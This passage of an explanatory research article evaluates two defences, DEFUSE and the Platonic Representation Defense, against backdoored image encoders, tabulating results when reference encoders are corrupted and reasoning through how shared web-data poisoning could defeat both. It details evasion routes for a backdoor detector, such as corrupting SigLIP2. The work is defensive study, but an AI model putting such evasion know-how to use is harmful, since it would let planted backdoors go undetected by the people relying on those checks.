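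The evidence for both new methods, *DEFUSE* and the Platonic Representation Defense, comes from teams that share Tuo Chen, Minjing Dong and Jie Gui, who also worked on the Noisy Alignment attack. An independent test would be valuable, especially since several attacks in this field did worse when other groups tried them.

### When the reference encoders have the same backdoor

Both methods assume the reference encoders are clean. Chen and colleagues partly tested this assumption by simulating an attacker who knows the defence and has corrupted some of four references. They also used AIMv2 and VLM2Vec as references.

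| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence tolerates three corrupted references if SigLIP2 is clean, but corrupting SigLIP2 alone does serious damage. The network evidently relies on SigLIP2 far more than on the others, so adding references gives less protection than you would expect from their number. When DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the two default references, were both corrupted, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time even though two clean references remained.

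Unlike a real backdoor, the simulation also destroyed accuracy on clean images, which fell to 4.3% with DINOv2 and SigLIP2 corrupted. A user would notice that immediately. References with a real backdoor would behave normally on clean images, so the failure would go unnoticed until someone used the trigger.

*DEFUSE* does not test a backdoored reference encoder. Neither team pre-trained the suspect encoder and the references on web collections containing the same poisoned images, so any prediction about that case is an inference from how the methods work.

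Suppose the suspect encoder and DINOv2 had both learned to link the same patch with Rottweilers. Given an image of a cat with the patch, *DEFUSE* would generate a picture of a Rottweiler. When DINOv2 compared this picture with the original, which still carries the patch, it would represent both as Rottweilers. The similarity would be high, so the image would pass. The Platonic Representation Defense would fail in the same way, since all the encoders would make the same error.

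This is more likely if one set of poisoned images can affect several large collections. More than one crawler might collect stamped photographs that an attacker posts publicly online, but each developer selects images differently, and nobody has shown that a few hundred photographs can plant a backdoor in an encoder trained on a billion unlabelled images. The risk may be greater for SigLIP2 because it learns from images with text. Attacks on captioned images have worked with very small shares of poisoned data, and a stamped photograph of a Rottweiler with the correct caption could poison models trained with or without text.

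A user can reduce the risk by choosing a reference that the attacker could not have reached, such as one trained on a small, checked dataset or finished before the suspect images went online. The loss of accuracy can be small. When *DEFUSE* used an image network trained with labels instead of DINOv2, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.981 for the attack with poisoned captions and from 0.902 to 0.885 for CTRL, but it fell further for BadEncoder, from 0.931 to 0.822.
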